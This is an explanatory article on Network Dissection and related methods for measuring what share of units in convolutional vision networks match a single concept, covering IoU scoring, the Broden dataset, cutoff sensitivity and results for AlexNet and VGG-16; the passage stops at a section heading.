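# What share of units in vision networks match a single concept: the figures from Network Dissection and its successors

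## What is counted when a unit is said to match a concept?

Convolutional neural networks are programs that learn from example images to recognise objects, scenes and other visual content. Each of their layers contains between a few dozen and a few thousand small computing elements called units. Some units fire on things that people have names for, such as lamps, dogs or the colour red. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced an automatic way to find such units by comparing the image regions where a unit fires with regions that people have outlined and named. If the overlap is large enough, the unit counts as matching the concept. Researchers have since used the share of matching units in a layer as evidence about how many units in a vision network stand for one thing rather than several.

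### Units and activation maps

An image enters the network as a grid of pixels with three numbers each, for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, which are small blocks of weights. In an example from Stanford's CS231n course notes, *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)*, a first-layer filter covers 5 by 5 pixels in all three colours, so it has 75 weights. The layer places the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it and adds up the products. A high sum means that the patch resembles the pattern in the weights. The layer repeats this with the same weights at every position, and the sums form a two-dimensional grid called the activation map. The next layer takes the stack of maps from all the filters as its input, so later filters can respond to a honeycomb or a wheel, while the first ones respond only to edges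 and blotches of colour.

Here, a unit is one filter together with the map it produces. AlexNet, an early network, has 256 units in its fifth and last convolutional layer, each of which produces a map of 13 by 13 values. On their project page, Bau and colleagues list unit 13 of this layer under "lamps", in a version of AlexNet trained to classify scenes. If a photograph of a bedroom has a lamp at the upper left, a few values near the upper left of the unit's map will be high and the rest of the 169 will be at or near zero. If the lamp were further to the right, the high values would be too, because the same filter is applied at every position. The map therefore records where the unit fires as well as how strongly, so it can be compared with a hand-drawn outline of the lamp.

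Many papers call a unit a neuron, which can mislead because in another usage, also described in CS231n, each value in a unit's map is the output of its own neuron. AlexNet's first layer has 96 units but 290,400 neurons in this other sense (55 × 55 × 96). Shares of matched units are fractions of the smaller number.

### Units with several meanings

Some units are harder to match to a single concept than the lamp unit. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit in InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google, that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. To check whether the unit picks up some subtle visual property that cats and cars share, the researchers looked at images that an optimiser had built to excite it. The images contained eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a common element. A unit that responds to several unrelated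 things is called polysemantic.

The idea that one unit can have several meanings is older than the term "polysemantic". *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces it in machine learning to work by Nguyen and colleagues on "multifaceted" neurons, and notes that Hinton discussed such units as early as 1981.

The main difficulty is deciding when concepts are "unrelated". *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), a study of language models, separates polysemantic neurons from faceted ones. A neuron that fires on knives, forks and spoons is faceted, because these are all cutlery, while one that fires on dice and on poetry is polysemantic. The paper acknowledges that "shared meaning" has no agreed definition and that the distinction is subjective for now. Vision networks have many borderline cases. Bau and colleagues describe a unit that fires on both horses and dogs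 as a generalisation of a concept, but someone who cares about telling horses from dogs could equally call it a mixture.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, set a stricter test. They define a unit as polysemantic if it is strongly active for two distinct concepts and changing those activations alters the network's behaviour with respect to both. A unit that fires on cars would fail the second condition if nothing later in the network used that activation. Matching a unit to labelled images involves no such intervention, so it can provide evidence only about the first condition.

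Researchers want to know how common polysemantic units are because this determines whether they can read a network one unit at a time. If a lamp unit connects strongly to a bedroom unit in the next layer, the weight between them is easy to interpret. But if one unit with five meanings feeds another with five, Olah and colleagues point out, the single weight stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider separately. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) argues that units responding to, say, dogs, violins and oceans make it hard to attribute a network's behaviour to particular components, to explain it or to steer it, and it splits each such unit into several cleaner ones. Splitting is much more worthwhile if mixed units are the normal case than if they are rare.

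Olah and colleagues suggest that polysemantic units result from what they call superposition. They found a fairly clean car unit in a middle layer of InceptionV1. The next layer had none, and instead spread the car signal over several units that mostly responded to dogs. They argue that this lets the network represent more things than it has units, and that a later layer can tell the two signals apart because cars and dogs seldom appear together. If this is right, training should be expected to produce polysemantic units wherever a layer has more things to represent than units.

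Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) write in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* that most neurons in today's large models are not easily interpretable, but the work they cite for this examined a language model. Interpretable units in vision networks have to be counted separately, and researchers have been doing so for longer than they have in language models.

### The hand count of 2014

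The first counts were made by people looking at pictures. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) studied two networks with the AlexNet design. One had learned to sort 1.3 million images into 1,000 object categories. The other had learned to sort 2.4 million photographs into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedroom, kitchen or art gallery, and its training data contained no object labels.

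For each unit, the researchers collected the images that activated it most strongly from a pool of about 200,000. To find which part of each image was responsible, they made about 5,000 copies of it, each with a small patch of random pixels in a different place, and recorded how much the unit's activation changed. A large change meant that the unit had been responding to what the patch covered. In the last layer they examined this way, the responsible region averaged about 72 pixels across in the scene network, although a unit in that layer could in principle respond to a region 195 pixels across.

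Crowd workers then saw the top 60 images for a unit, cropped to the relevant regions. They named the common theme in their own words, marked the images that did not fit it, and assigned the theme to one of six groups, ranging from simple elements and colours to whole scenes. To check that workers were paying attention, the researchers added three images on which the unit had scored very low, which workers had to reject before they could submit the task. A unit's precision was the percentage of images that fitted its theme. Around 60% of the units in each layer had a precision above 75%.

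In both networks, units in the early layers mostly responded to colours and simple elements, and many units in the last layers responded to objects. The scene network developed more object units than the network trained with object labels, probably because objects help identify scenes. The number of units per object correlated at 0.84 with how often that object was the most informative one for telling scenes apart, but only at 0.54 with how often it appeared in a separate collection of annotated scenes.

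The 60% figure is an early, generous estimate of the share of units that stand for one thing. A unit could pass with up to 14 of its 60 images off the theme, so a smaller second meaning would not have disqualified it. The workers also saw none of the images that activated the unit moderately. The result also depended on the procedure. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) describes a later use of hand-written labels for the scene network, in which three raters wrote a short phrase for each unit and other raters judged whether the phrase was valid. By that standard, 194 of the 256 units in the fifth layer were interpretable, or 76%.

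Hand labelling is also slow. AlexNet's five convolutional layers have 1,376 units, so at 60 images per unit, one worker would have to make more than 82,000 judgements to cover the network once. Later designs are far larger. ResNet has more than 2,000 units in its last convolutional layer alone. Zhou, Bau and colleagues give this as the reason for automating the work. Once people have outlined and named the contents of a set of images, a program can compare any unit of any network with those outlines. However, the program can assign only concepts from a fixed list, whereas the crowd workers of 2014 could write down whatever they saw.

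### Share, variety and strength

An automatic comparison assigns each unit its best-matching concept and a score for the match. In Network Dissection the score is the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the unit's firing regions and the concept's outlines, divided by the total area they cover together. These scores support three different summaries of a layer, and discussions of "interpretable units" often switch between them.

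The *matched share* is the fraction of units whose best score passes a cutoff. The number of *unique concepts* is how many different concepts those units match. The *average score* is the mean of the best scores over all units, including those below the cutoff.

Suppose a layer has 10 units and the cutoff for a match is a score of 0.04. Three units match "lamp", with scores of 0.12, 0.09 and 0.06. Two match "car", at 0.10 and 0.05, and one matches "grass", at 0.06. The other four fall below the cutoff, at 0.03, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.02, and one of the two at 0.03 also has "lamp" as its best concept. Six of the ten units therefore match, they cover three concepts, and the average score across all ten is 0.058. Small changes to the layer can alter any one of these three summaries without changing the other two.

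| Invented layer | Matched share | Unique concepts | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 60% | 3 | 0.058 |
| The two weaker lamp units match "sofa" and "tree" instead, with the same scores | 60% | 5 | 0.058 |
| The best lamp unit scores 0.22 instead of 0.12 | 60% | 3 | 0.068 |
| The unmatched lamp unit rises to 0.05 and the best one falls to 0.10 | 70% | 3 | 0.058 |

Real layers have the same redundancy. In the last layer of the 2014 scene network, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues counted 15 units for buildings, 9 for people and 6 for lamps, so 30 units matched three concepts. Each lamp unit preferred a particular type of lamp, so the six were not plain duplicates, but a list with the single entry "lamp" would merge them.

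Bau and colleagues call a matched unit a "detector" and a concept with at least one matched unit a "unique detector", and they grade a layer by its number of unique detectors. Dividing that number by the number of units can understate the share of units that match a concept. In the invented layer, it gives 30%, half the true figure. The unique count is a reasonable measure of how varied a layer's concepts are, but the matched share is the relevant number for how many units represent a single concept, though it too needs careful interpretation.

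### Units that match nothing

Some of the unmatched units may be polysemantic, but a unit can miss the cutoff for other reasons.

The simplest reason an understandable unit may match no concept is that its concept is missing from the list. Bau and colleagues warn that such a unit will score badly if their labelled images do not include its concept. Olah and colleagues describe a likely example, the high-low frequency detector, which hardly anyone would think to include in a list of objects, materials and colours. These units puzzled the researchers at first but turned out to do something simple: they fire where there is fine detail on one side of a patch and smooth texture on the other, as happens at the edge of an object in front of a blurred background.

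Other units may follow a consistent pattern that no ordinary word describes. Barez and colleagues allow for this by requiring a concept to be distinct and reusable, but not to have a natural human description. Some units may also be poorly trained. In the 2014 scene network, 115 of the 256 units in the last layer examined did not detect objects, and Zhou, Khosla and colleagues left open whether this reflected incomplete learning or a second kind of representation built on textures and parts.

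Matched units may also have more than one meaning. A unit can pass the cutoff for several concepts, and Network Dissection keeps only the best, so the cat-and-car unit could be counted as a cat unit. The 60% in the invented layer is therefore weak evidence of how many units have a single meaning. The number could be as high as ten, if the six matched units respond to nothing else and the other four each follow some unlisted pattern, or as low as zero, if the six also fire on unrelated things and the four are mixtures.

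## How does Network Dissection label a unit, and what share did it find?

Network Dissection tests how well each unit outlines a single concept in photographs. It involves no training. A program passes every labelled image through the network once and scores the results. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) say in the notes released with their code that this takes about 40 minutes for the last convolutional layer of AlexNet.

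### The labelled images

The image collection is called Broden, short for "Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset". In a 2017 talk, Bau and colleagues said it contained 63,305 images and 1,197 concepts. They assembled it from five existing collections: ADE, Pascal-Context, Pascal-Part, OpenSurfaces and the Describable Textures Dataset. The concepts fall into six categories.

| Category | Average number of images per concept | Number of concepts | Source of the labels |
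|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 491 | 584 | ADE and Pascal-Context |
| Scene | 38 | 468 | ADE |
| Part | 854 | 234 | ADE and Pascal-Part |
| Texture | 140 | 47 | Describable Textures Dataset |
| Material | 1,703 | 32 | OpenSurfaces |
| Colour | 59,250 | 11 | Computed from the pixels |

The category counts add up to 179 more than the stated total of 1,197. Some words belong to two categories ("skyscraper", for example, is both an object and a scene), so the total probably counts each such word once.

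Labels for objects, parts and materials apply to individual pixels, while scene and texture labels apply to a whole image. A program also gave each pixel one of eleven common colour names. A pixel can therefore have several labels. If Pascal-Part marks a black pixel as "left front cat leg", Bau and colleagues record it as "cat", "leg" and "black". They merged synonyms across collections, ignored positions such as "left" and "top", and kept only labels with at least ten images. They also excluded 29 synonyms that were too general, such as "machine" for "car".

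Combining collections in this way leaves gaps in the labels. For example, a photo in a texture collection may show a lamp, but only the fabric is labeled. If a unit fires on the lamp, it would look like a mistake based on the labels alone. The scoring rule described below deals with this.

### From activation map to mask

The program first collects the activation maps. A unit in AlexNet's last convolutional layer produces 169 values per image, or about 10.7 million over all of Broden.

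It then sets the unit's activation threshold to the value that the unit exceeds at 0.5% of all these positions. For this layer, that is about 53,500 positions, or fewer than one per image on average. Because each unit has its own threshold, a unit whose activations are all small counts as "on" just as often as one whose activations are large. A unit that responds to nothing recognisable is also on at 0.5% of positions, but these are scattered over many kinds of thing, while a lamp unit's positions cluster on lamps.

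A map of 13 by 13 values is much coarser than AlexNet's input image of 227 by 227 pixels, so the program enlarges the map by bilinear interpolation. It places each value at the centre of the image region that the unit covers at that position, and gives every pixel in between a weighted average of the four surrounding values, with nearer values counting for more. If two neighbouring values in a row are 2 and 10, the pixel halfway between them gets 6, and the pixel three quarters of the way from the 2 to the 10 gets 8.

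Finally, the unit's mask for that image includes every pixel at or above the activation threshold. With a threshold of 8, the mask in this example would begin three quarters of the way from the first value to the second. Because the original values lie more than a dozen pixels apart, the masks are smooth blobs that can cover a lampshade fairly well but cannot follow a thin lamp stand. Some of the mismatch between a unit and its concept therefore comes from the coarseness of the activation map rather than from what the unit has learned.

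### Scoring the overlap

The score for unit *k* and concept *c* is the intersection over union, taken over the whole dataset:

IoU(k, c) = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

Here M(x) is the unit's mask for image *x*, L(x) is the area labelled with concept *c*, and the vertical bars denote the number of pixels. The sums include only images that have at least one label from the same category as *c*, so a unit is not penalised for firing on lamps in photographs where nobody outlined any objects.

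Suppose Broden had only four images of 100 pixels each. The first three have object labels, and the fourth has only a texture label. The table shows how one unit is scored against "lamp", which is an object.

| Image | Pixels in the unit's mask | Pixels labelled "lamp" | Pixels in both | Pixels in either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Bedroom | 12 | 20 | 8 | 24 |
| 2. Living room | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
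| 3. Street | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 4. Fabric (no object labels) | 10 | – | left out | left out |
| Total | | | 8 | 60 |

The IoU is 8/60, or 0.13. It is below 1 because the unit covers only part of the lamp in the bedroom, misses the lamp in the living room, and fires on something else in the street. The bedroom alone would score 8/24, or 0.33, but the method adds up the pixels over all images before dividing, so errors in the other images lower the score.

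The program repeats this for every concept. Suppose the bedroom also contains a bed of 40 pixels, and the other four mask pixels fall on it. The overlap with "bed" is then 4 pixels, and the combined area is 48 pixels in the bedroom plus 6 in the street, so the score is 4/54, or 0.07. For the texture "striped", only the fabric image counts. If the label covers all 100 of its pixels, the score is 10/100, or 0.10. All three scores exceed the cutoff of 0.04, which Bau and colleagues chose for their comparisons between networks, but the program labels the unit only with the highest-scoring concept, "lamp", and leaves the other two out of the results.

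Real scores also tend to be low. The lamp unit that Bau and colleagues used to illustrate the method in their talk has an IoU of 0.12, which means that the unit's mask and the outlined lamps overlap in 12% of the total area they cover.

Part of the reason is that the formula limits how high a score can go. The overlap can't be larger than the smaller of the two areas, so a unit that is on at about 0.5% of pixels can't score well against a concept that covers far more. Colours are the clearest case, because every pixel has one. With eleven colours, the average colour covers 9% of pixels, and a unit that fired only on a colour that common would score about 0.5/9, or 0.055. No unit can reach 0.04 for a colour that covers more than an eighth of pixels.

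### The share in AlexNet

The most detailed counts are for AlexNet's last convolutional layer, conv5, after training on Places, a large collection of scene photographs. Some published figures are for the version of Places with 205 kinds of scene, and others are for the version with 365.

According to the talk, 81 of the 256 units (32%) in the network trained on 365 kinds of scene were object detectors with an IoU above 0.04, covering 40 different objects. The detectors included a road unit with an IoU of 0.15, a car unit at 0.13, and two mountain units at 0.13 and 0.11. This count leaves out textures, scenes, parts, materials and colours, so the share of units in this network that match any concept is at least 32% and probably higher.

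Counts that include all six categories are available for the version with 205 kinds of scene. MIT CSAIL, the computer science laboratory where the method was developed, hosts result pages that list every unit in a layer with its best concept and score. Two of these pages describe copies of the network saved late in training. MIT CSAIL lists 102 of 256 units (40%) as matched in the earlier copy, covering 64 concepts, and 99 units (39%) in the later one, covering 61 concepts.

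The counts below come from the two lists. The first column of figures breaks down the 194 units that people found interpretable in the hand labelling that Zhou and colleagues describe.

| Category | Units labelled by hand | Earlier snapshot: units (concepts) | Later snapshot: units (concepts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 114 | 53 (32) | 51 (31) |
| Texture | 23 | 35 (20) | 36 (19) |
| Scene | 21 | 8 (7) | 5 (5) |
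| Part | 16 | 3 (3) | 4 (4) |
| Material | 8 | 2 (1) | 2 (1) |
| Colour | 12 | 1 (1) | 1 (1) |
| Total | 194 | 102 (64) | 99 (61) |

Neither snapshot is the finished network, which has its own entry on the project page of Bau and colleagues. But the two snapshots are very similar, with 96 units that match a concept in both, 90 of them with the same label. The finished network therefore probably has a share of around 40% too. This is an estimate based on snapshots close to it in training, not a published result.

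The six units that changed labels show how much can depend on a small difference between scores. Unit 138 went from "mountain snowy", a scene, to "mountain", an object, while its score stayed at 0.14. Unit 231 went from "sofa", an object, to "seat cushion", a part. Neither change reveals much about what the unit responds to, but both alter the category counts. Unit 204's change from "road" to "ceiling" is harder to dismiss because those concepts are less alike. Training may have changed the unit between the snapshots, or it may have responded to both concepts all along, with scores close enough for a small shift to reverse their order.

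The talk's count of 81 object units is high compared with the 51 and 53 in the snapshots. The training data differed, and the counting method probably did too. The result pages put each unit only in the category of its best concept, while the plotting scripts that Bau and colleagues released count a unit in every category where its best match within that category passes 0.04. These scripts would count the unit in the worked example as both an object detector, for "lamp", and a texture detector, for "striped". If the chart in the talk came from such a script, some of its 81 units would have a texture or a scene as their best match overall. Category counts made this way can't be added up to give the number of matched units, because some units may be counted more than once.

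People labelling by hand found an interpretation for about three quarters of the units, while the automatic method found one for about two fifths. The hand-labelled network and the snapshots share a design and a set of training images but may not be the same copy, so small differences mean little. The gap here is more than 90 units, which is too large to dismiss for that reason.

Most of the gap is in objects, where people found more than twice as many units as the program did. A person who sees lamps in most of the highlighted patches will write "lamp" even if the unit misses many other lamps, whereas every missed lamp lowers the unit's IoU. In each snapshot, one unit has "lamp" as its best concept, with an IoU just below the cutoff.

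For textures, by contrast, the program matched more units (35 or 36) than people named (23). People and the program can also label the same unit differently. Bau and colleagues report that raters described one unit in an earlier layer of AlexNet as responding to windows, while Network Dissection labelled it "chequered". A façade with rows of windows looks chequered, so either label could be right. Some of the units the program matched to textures may therefore be ones a person would have classed as objects.

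People gave 12 units colour labels, while the program found one colour unit, "red", with a score of 0.08 in both snapshots. The limit on colour scores is a likely cause of the gap. Several other units in the two lists have green, blue, pink or white as their best concept, but all score 0.03 or less. A person can recognise a blue unit from a page of blue patches, but the program compares those patches with all the blue in Broden.

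The 40% figure therefore underestimates how many units people would find interpretable, though it may overestimate how many respond to only one thing.

### The 2020 version

When the method relies on hand-drawn outlines, it can only use images that have them. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) removed this restriction by using a segmentation model, a separate network that assigns concepts to the pixels of any image. The model had learned from ADE, one of the sources of Broden. The researchers used its masks as the reference, which let them test a scene classifier on photographs from Places that they had held back from training.

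The IoU formula is essentially the same, and so is the cutoff of 4%, but several other settings differ:

| | 2017 version | 2020 version |
|---|---|---|
| Reference masks | Mostly human labels, with colours computed | Segmentation model, with colours computed |
| Images | Broden | Held-out images from Places |
| A unit is "on" at | 0.5% of positions | 1% of positions |
| Concepts | 1,197 | 1,825 |
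| Categories | Scene, object, part, material, texture, colour | Object, part, material, colour |

The longer list is less varied than its length suggests, because 1,340 of its 1,452 part concepts are halves of objects. To find units that specialise in a part of an object, the researchers divided each of their 335 object classes into top, bottom, left and right halves and treated each half as a part. The list also has no textures, although textures made up more than a third of the matched units in the AlexNet snapshots.

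The reference masks also contain errors. The segmentation model's average IoU is 23.4% for objects, 28.8% for parts and 54.2% for materials. A unit that followed human outlines perfectly would therefore score lower wherever the model was wrong. Shared mistakes can also raise a unit's score, for example if the model mistakes a certain kind of roof for a mountain and the unit fires on the same roofs. The averages do not show which effect is larger. Either way, a score from 2020 measures agreement with another network, and only indirectly agreement with people.

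The classifier in this study was VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers, trained on 365 kinds of scene. Its last convolutional layer, conv5_3, has 512 units. Bau and colleagues report that these units match 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours.

The 93 matches are counted by concept, and several concepts, including "airplane" and "head", match more than one unit. The paper has a chart of how many units match each concept, but its text doesn't include a total, so the result cannot be compared, as a share of units, with the 40% for AlexNet.

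Even the concept counts are hard to compare across versions, as the colours show. Units in conv5_3 match eight of the eleven colours, while those in the AlexNet snapshots match one. VGG-16 may well have more colour units, but the 2020 settings also make colours easier to match. A unit that is on at 1% of positions has a mask twice as large as under the 2017 settings, which raises the highest possible score for a colour covering 9% of pixels from about 0.055 to about 0.11. Some colours that no unit could have matched in 2017 could therefore be matched in 2020, without any change in what the units do.

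### Why the papers count concepts

Bau and colleagues had the share of matched units available when they chose to grade layers by the number of unique concepts. The released code calculates this share for every network, but the lines that would plot it are disabled. The script instead plots the number of unique concepts and the number of matched units.

The choice fits the purpose of Network Dissection, which was to find out how far a network separates the different things in its images and gives each its own unit. A layer with a hundred grass units would do badly by that standard, even if each matched grass closely.

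A layer can have many matched units but cover few distinct concepts. In a snapshot from early in AlexNet's training, MIT CSAIL lists 88 of the 256 units in conv5 as matched, or 34%, not far below the 39% and 40% in the late snapshots. But the 88 units cover only 29 concepts, less than half as many as in the late snapshots. Ten of the units match grass and nine match sky.

In a network that had barely begun training, MIT CSAIL lists 166 of the 384 units in the preceding layer, conv4, as matched. That is 43%, a higher share than in either late snapshot of conv5. The 166 units cover 20 concepts, and at least 19 of the units match grass, with scores up to 0.14. Grass fills large areas with one colour and a fine, even grain, so a filter with nearly random weights that happens to react to green or to fine detail will probably overlap with it, even if the network has learned nothing about grass.

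Ranking layers by their matched share would thus put a barely trained layer above a well-trained one. Counting concepts avoids this, because the nineteenth grass unit adds nothing to the total. But as in the invented layer, the count understates the share of matched units. In the earlier of the two late snapshots, 64 concepts for 256 units would suggest a share of 25% instead of 40%.

The conv4 result shows that 43% of units can match a concept before a network has learned much. Some of the matches counted in a trained network's share may also come from simple colours and textures that happen to coincide with a named thing.

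## How far does the cutoff decide the share?

The 40% for AlexNet is the share of units whose best IoU exceeds 0.04. With a cutoff of 0.025, about two thirds of the same units would match a concept, and with 0.055 about a quarter would. Whether any of these figures is more sensible than the others depends on how closely a unit must match a concept to reach a given IoU.

### What a score of 0.04 requires

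Let *m* be the fraction of pixels in the unit's mask, *p* the fraction labelled with the concept, and *o* the fraction in both. The mask and the concept together cover m + p − o, so the IoU is o / (m + p − o). For the IoU to reach a cutoff *c*, the overlap has to be at least

o = c(m + p) / (1 + c)

The activation threshold keeps a unit's mask at about 0.5% of all pixels. If lamps cover 1% of pixels, reaching the IoU cutoff of 0.04 requires an overlap of 0.04 × 0.015 / 1.04, or about 0.058% of all pixels. That is 11.5% of the mask and 5.8% of the lamp area. A unit could therefore match "lamp" even if its mask missed 94% of the lamp area and 88% of the mask fell on other things.

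That is still far better than chance. A randomly scattered mask would have 1% of its area on a concept of this size. Its IoU would be about 0.003, a twelfth of the cutoff. The table shows the same calculation for other concept sizes.

| Concept covers | Part of the mask that must lie on it | Part of the concept the mask must cover | IoU of a random mask | Highest possible IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
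| 0.1% of pixels | 4.6% | 23% | 0.0008 | 0.20 |
| 1% | 11.5% | 5.8% | 0.0033 | 0.50 |
| 5% | 42% | 4.2% | 0.0046 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 81% | 4.0% | 0.0048 | 0.05 |

A random mask never scores above 0.005 on average, however large the concept, so the 0.04 cutoff is always at least eight times the chance level. But the cutoff is laxer for rare concepts than for common ones. A unit can match a rare concept when less than a twentieth of its mask overlaps the concept, whereas matching a concept that covers a tenth of all pixels requires four fifths of the mask to overlap it.

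The last column is the smaller of the two areas divided by the larger. With *m* at 0.005, a concept can reach 0.04 only if it covers between 0.02% and 12.5% of pixels. The upper limit restricts colours, and the lower limit excludes some rare objects. Suppose 20,000 images have object labels. An object that appears in ten of them, the minimum for Broden, and fills a tenth of each covers 0.005% of pixels. Even a unit that fired on every instance of it could score no more than 0.01.

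These figures assume that *m* is 0.005 for every category. That is its value over the whole of Broden, but it can be quite different on the images that count towards a given category. A unit that responds to patterns might be on at 2% of pixels in the texture photographs and hardly at all elsewhere. Its ceiling for a texture covering 2% of those pixels would then be 1 instead of 0.25, which may partly explain why textures do so well in the AlexNet lists. The assumption is nearly exact for colours, because every image has colour labels.

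A concept that covers 1% of the pixels has to fill only 11.5% of a unit's mask to pass the cutoff, so a polysemantic unit could divide its mask among eight unrelated concepts of that size and pass for each of them. The cutoff would have to be 0.20 to guarantee that more than half of the mask lies on such a concept. The highest-scoring unit in either late AlexNet snapshot, a car unit, scores 0.19.

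### AlexNet at other cutoffs

MIT CSAIL lists all 256 units of conv5, including those that score below 0.04, with scores rounded to two decimals. A unit shown at 0.05 could have any score from 0.045 to 0.055, so the lists give exact counts only for cutoffs halfway between two printed values, such as 0.045. The exact count is also known for a cutoff of 0.04, because the page states it.

| Cutoff | Earlier snapshot: matched units | Later snapshot: matched units |
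|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 234 (91%) | 236 (92%) |
| 0.025 | 175 (68%) | 171 (67%) |
| 0.035 | 118 (46%) | 109 (43%) |
| 0.04 | 102 (40%) | 99 (39%) |
| 0.045 | 90 (35%) | 85 (33%) |
| 0.055 | 65 (25%) | 60 (23%) |
| 0.065 | 42 (16%) | 40 (16%) |
| 0.095 | 16 (6%) | 17 (7%) |

A cutoff of exactly 0.02 would put the share between 67% and 92%, and a cutoff of exactly 0.06 would put it between 16% and 25%. The share therefore varies widely even among cutoffs that all look low.

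The share is also sensitive to small changes in the cutoff around 0.04. In the earlier snapshot, 28 units have a printed score of 0.04, of which 12 pass and 16 fail. Raising the cutoff by 0.005 reduces the share to 35%, and lowering it by the same amount increases the share to 46%. No gap in the scores near the cutoff separates units with a clear concept from units without one. The cutoff is also close to the average best score over all 256 units, which is about 0.042.

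The stability of the labels also declines gradually, with no break at the 0.04 cutoff. Of the units that matched in the earlier snapshot, 94% have the same best concept in MIT CSAIL's later one, compared with 84% of those that scored between 0.025 and 0.04 and 78% of those that scored lower. If the labels below the cutoff were arbitrary, they should change much more often than this. However, this is weak evidence that the lower labels mean anything, because the two snapshots have similar weights and were tested on the same images, so even a filter that had learned nothing useful would tend to keep its label.

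A lower cutoff also changes the mix of concepts. In the earlier snapshot, lowering it from 0.04 to 0.025 raises the number of scene units from 8 to 23 and colour units from 1 to 6, but texture units only from 35 to 46. It also brings the total closer to the 194 units that people found interpretable by hand. A cutoff of around 0.02 would match that total, but this does not make it the right cutoff, since the program and the people might pick different units.

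Raising the cutoff doesn't remove all the coincidental matches either. The best grass unit in the barely trained conv4 scores higher than all but two of the units in the earlier of the late conv5 snapshots.

To avoid choosing a cutoff, one can plot the share of units against every possible cutoff and report the area under the curve. For cutoffs from 0 to 1, this area equals the average of the units' best scores, which was 0.042 in the earlier snapshot. *Semantic Bottlenecks* (Losch, Fritz and Schiele, 2021) proposes a metric called the Area Under inspectability Curve to measure how well units align with concepts, and reports that layers built to align with concepts scored up to six times higher on it than ordinary layers. An area like this is useful for comparing networks, but it is not a share of units, and an average of 0.042 could come from a few high-scoring units or many mediocre ones.

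### The activation threshold

The result also depends on the fraction of positions at which a unit counts as "on". Zhou and colleagues varied this fraction from 0.25% to 4% for conv5 of AlexNet. Below the usual 0.5%, they found fewer objects, because the small masks missed some of them. Above it, more units received labels for general things such as colours, textures and large regions.

For example, one unit is sensitive to paintings and another to horses. At a cutoff of 0.5%, their labels reflect this difference, but at looser cutoffs the best label for both is "brown".

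The overlap arithmetic explains much of this. At an activation threshold of 0.25%, no concept that covers more than 6.25% of pixels can reach an IoU of 0.04. At 4%, no concept is too large to reach it, and the maximum IoU for a colour that covers 9% of pixels is 0.44, up from 0.055 at the usual setting. Chance scores rise too. Against such a colour, a random mask scores about 0.005 at the usual setting and 0.028 at 4%, so a cutoff of 0.04 goes from eight times the chance level to less than one and a half times. Anyone who loosens the activation threshold would have to raise the IoU cutoff to keep the same standard. The 2020 version did not raise it, so its cutoff was somewhat easier to pass by chance.

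Zhou and colleagues chose a tight cutoff to bring out what each unit selects most specifically. This is reasonable, but the resulting labels describe only a unit's strongest responses. The horse unit also responds weakly to many brown things that are not horses, and if later layers use those weaker values, "horse" is an incomplete account of the unit. Whether the unit has one meaning or two depends on whether its mild sensitivity to brown counts as a separate meaning.

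### Is 0.04 too low?

Freiesleben (2023) argues in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* that the evidence for concepts in single units is weak, partly because of the cutoff. He calls 0.04 "surprisingly low" and points out that Bau and colleagues do not explain it. He adds that even their best examples reach an IoU of only about 30%. *In Review of Network Dissection*, a set of slides by Dos Santos Ferreira (2025) for a seminar at Cambridge, also lists the 4% threshold as a weakness.

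The point about the best examples is less damaging than it sounds. A unit that is on at 0.5% of pixels cannot score above 0.50 for a concept that covers 1%, so a score of 0.30 would be three fifths of the maximum, with 69% of the unit's active pixels falling on the concept. The objection to the 0.04 cutoff is stronger. The chance level gives a reason for using a cutoff of about this size to exclude units unrelated to the concept, but not for treating the units that pass as standing for that concept alone.

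Bau and colleagues anticipated part of this objection in 2017. They wrote that a different cutoff changes the number of detectors in every network but not the order of the networks. Later users of the method have relied on this. For example, *Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models* (2021) applies the method to chest X-rays with a cutoff of 0.04. It acknowledges that the cutoff affects the number of detectors and says that the comparison between models is what matters.

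If one network has more detectors than another at every cutoff, the choice of cutoff cannot reverse the comparison. But the order could be the same whether 10% or 70% of AlexNet's units matched a concept, so a stable order doesn't support reading 40% as the share of units that stand for a single concept.

Even for comparisons, we can't infer the size of a difference from a stable order. In *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) ran Network Dissection on two copies of VGG-16, one from the software library TorchVision and the other from the Network Dissection project. Both were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of object photographs. They counted the unique concepts in two layers with and without the cutoff. Without it, every unit keeps its best concept, so the matched share is always 100%.

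| Layer and copy | Unique concepts without a cutoff | Unique concepts above 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| Conv4_3, TorchVision | 114 | 51 |
| Conv4_3, Network Dissection | 118 | 47 |
| Conv5_3, TorchVision | 144 | 96 |
| Conv5_3, Network Dissection | 144 | 102 |

Conv5_3 has a higher share than conv4_3 with or without the cutoff, as Bau and colleagues would predict. Its share is about a quarter higher without the cutoff and about double with it. The two copies also swap order in conv4_3, but the differences there are small enough to ignore, and rankings of nearly equal shares are probably unstable in general.

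The cutoff can also change the order of the categories within a layer. In conv5_3 of the TorchVision copy, units cover more scenes than textures (31 versus 29) when every label counts, but fewer scenes than textures (11 versus 24) when only labels above 0.04 count.

### Other ways to score a match

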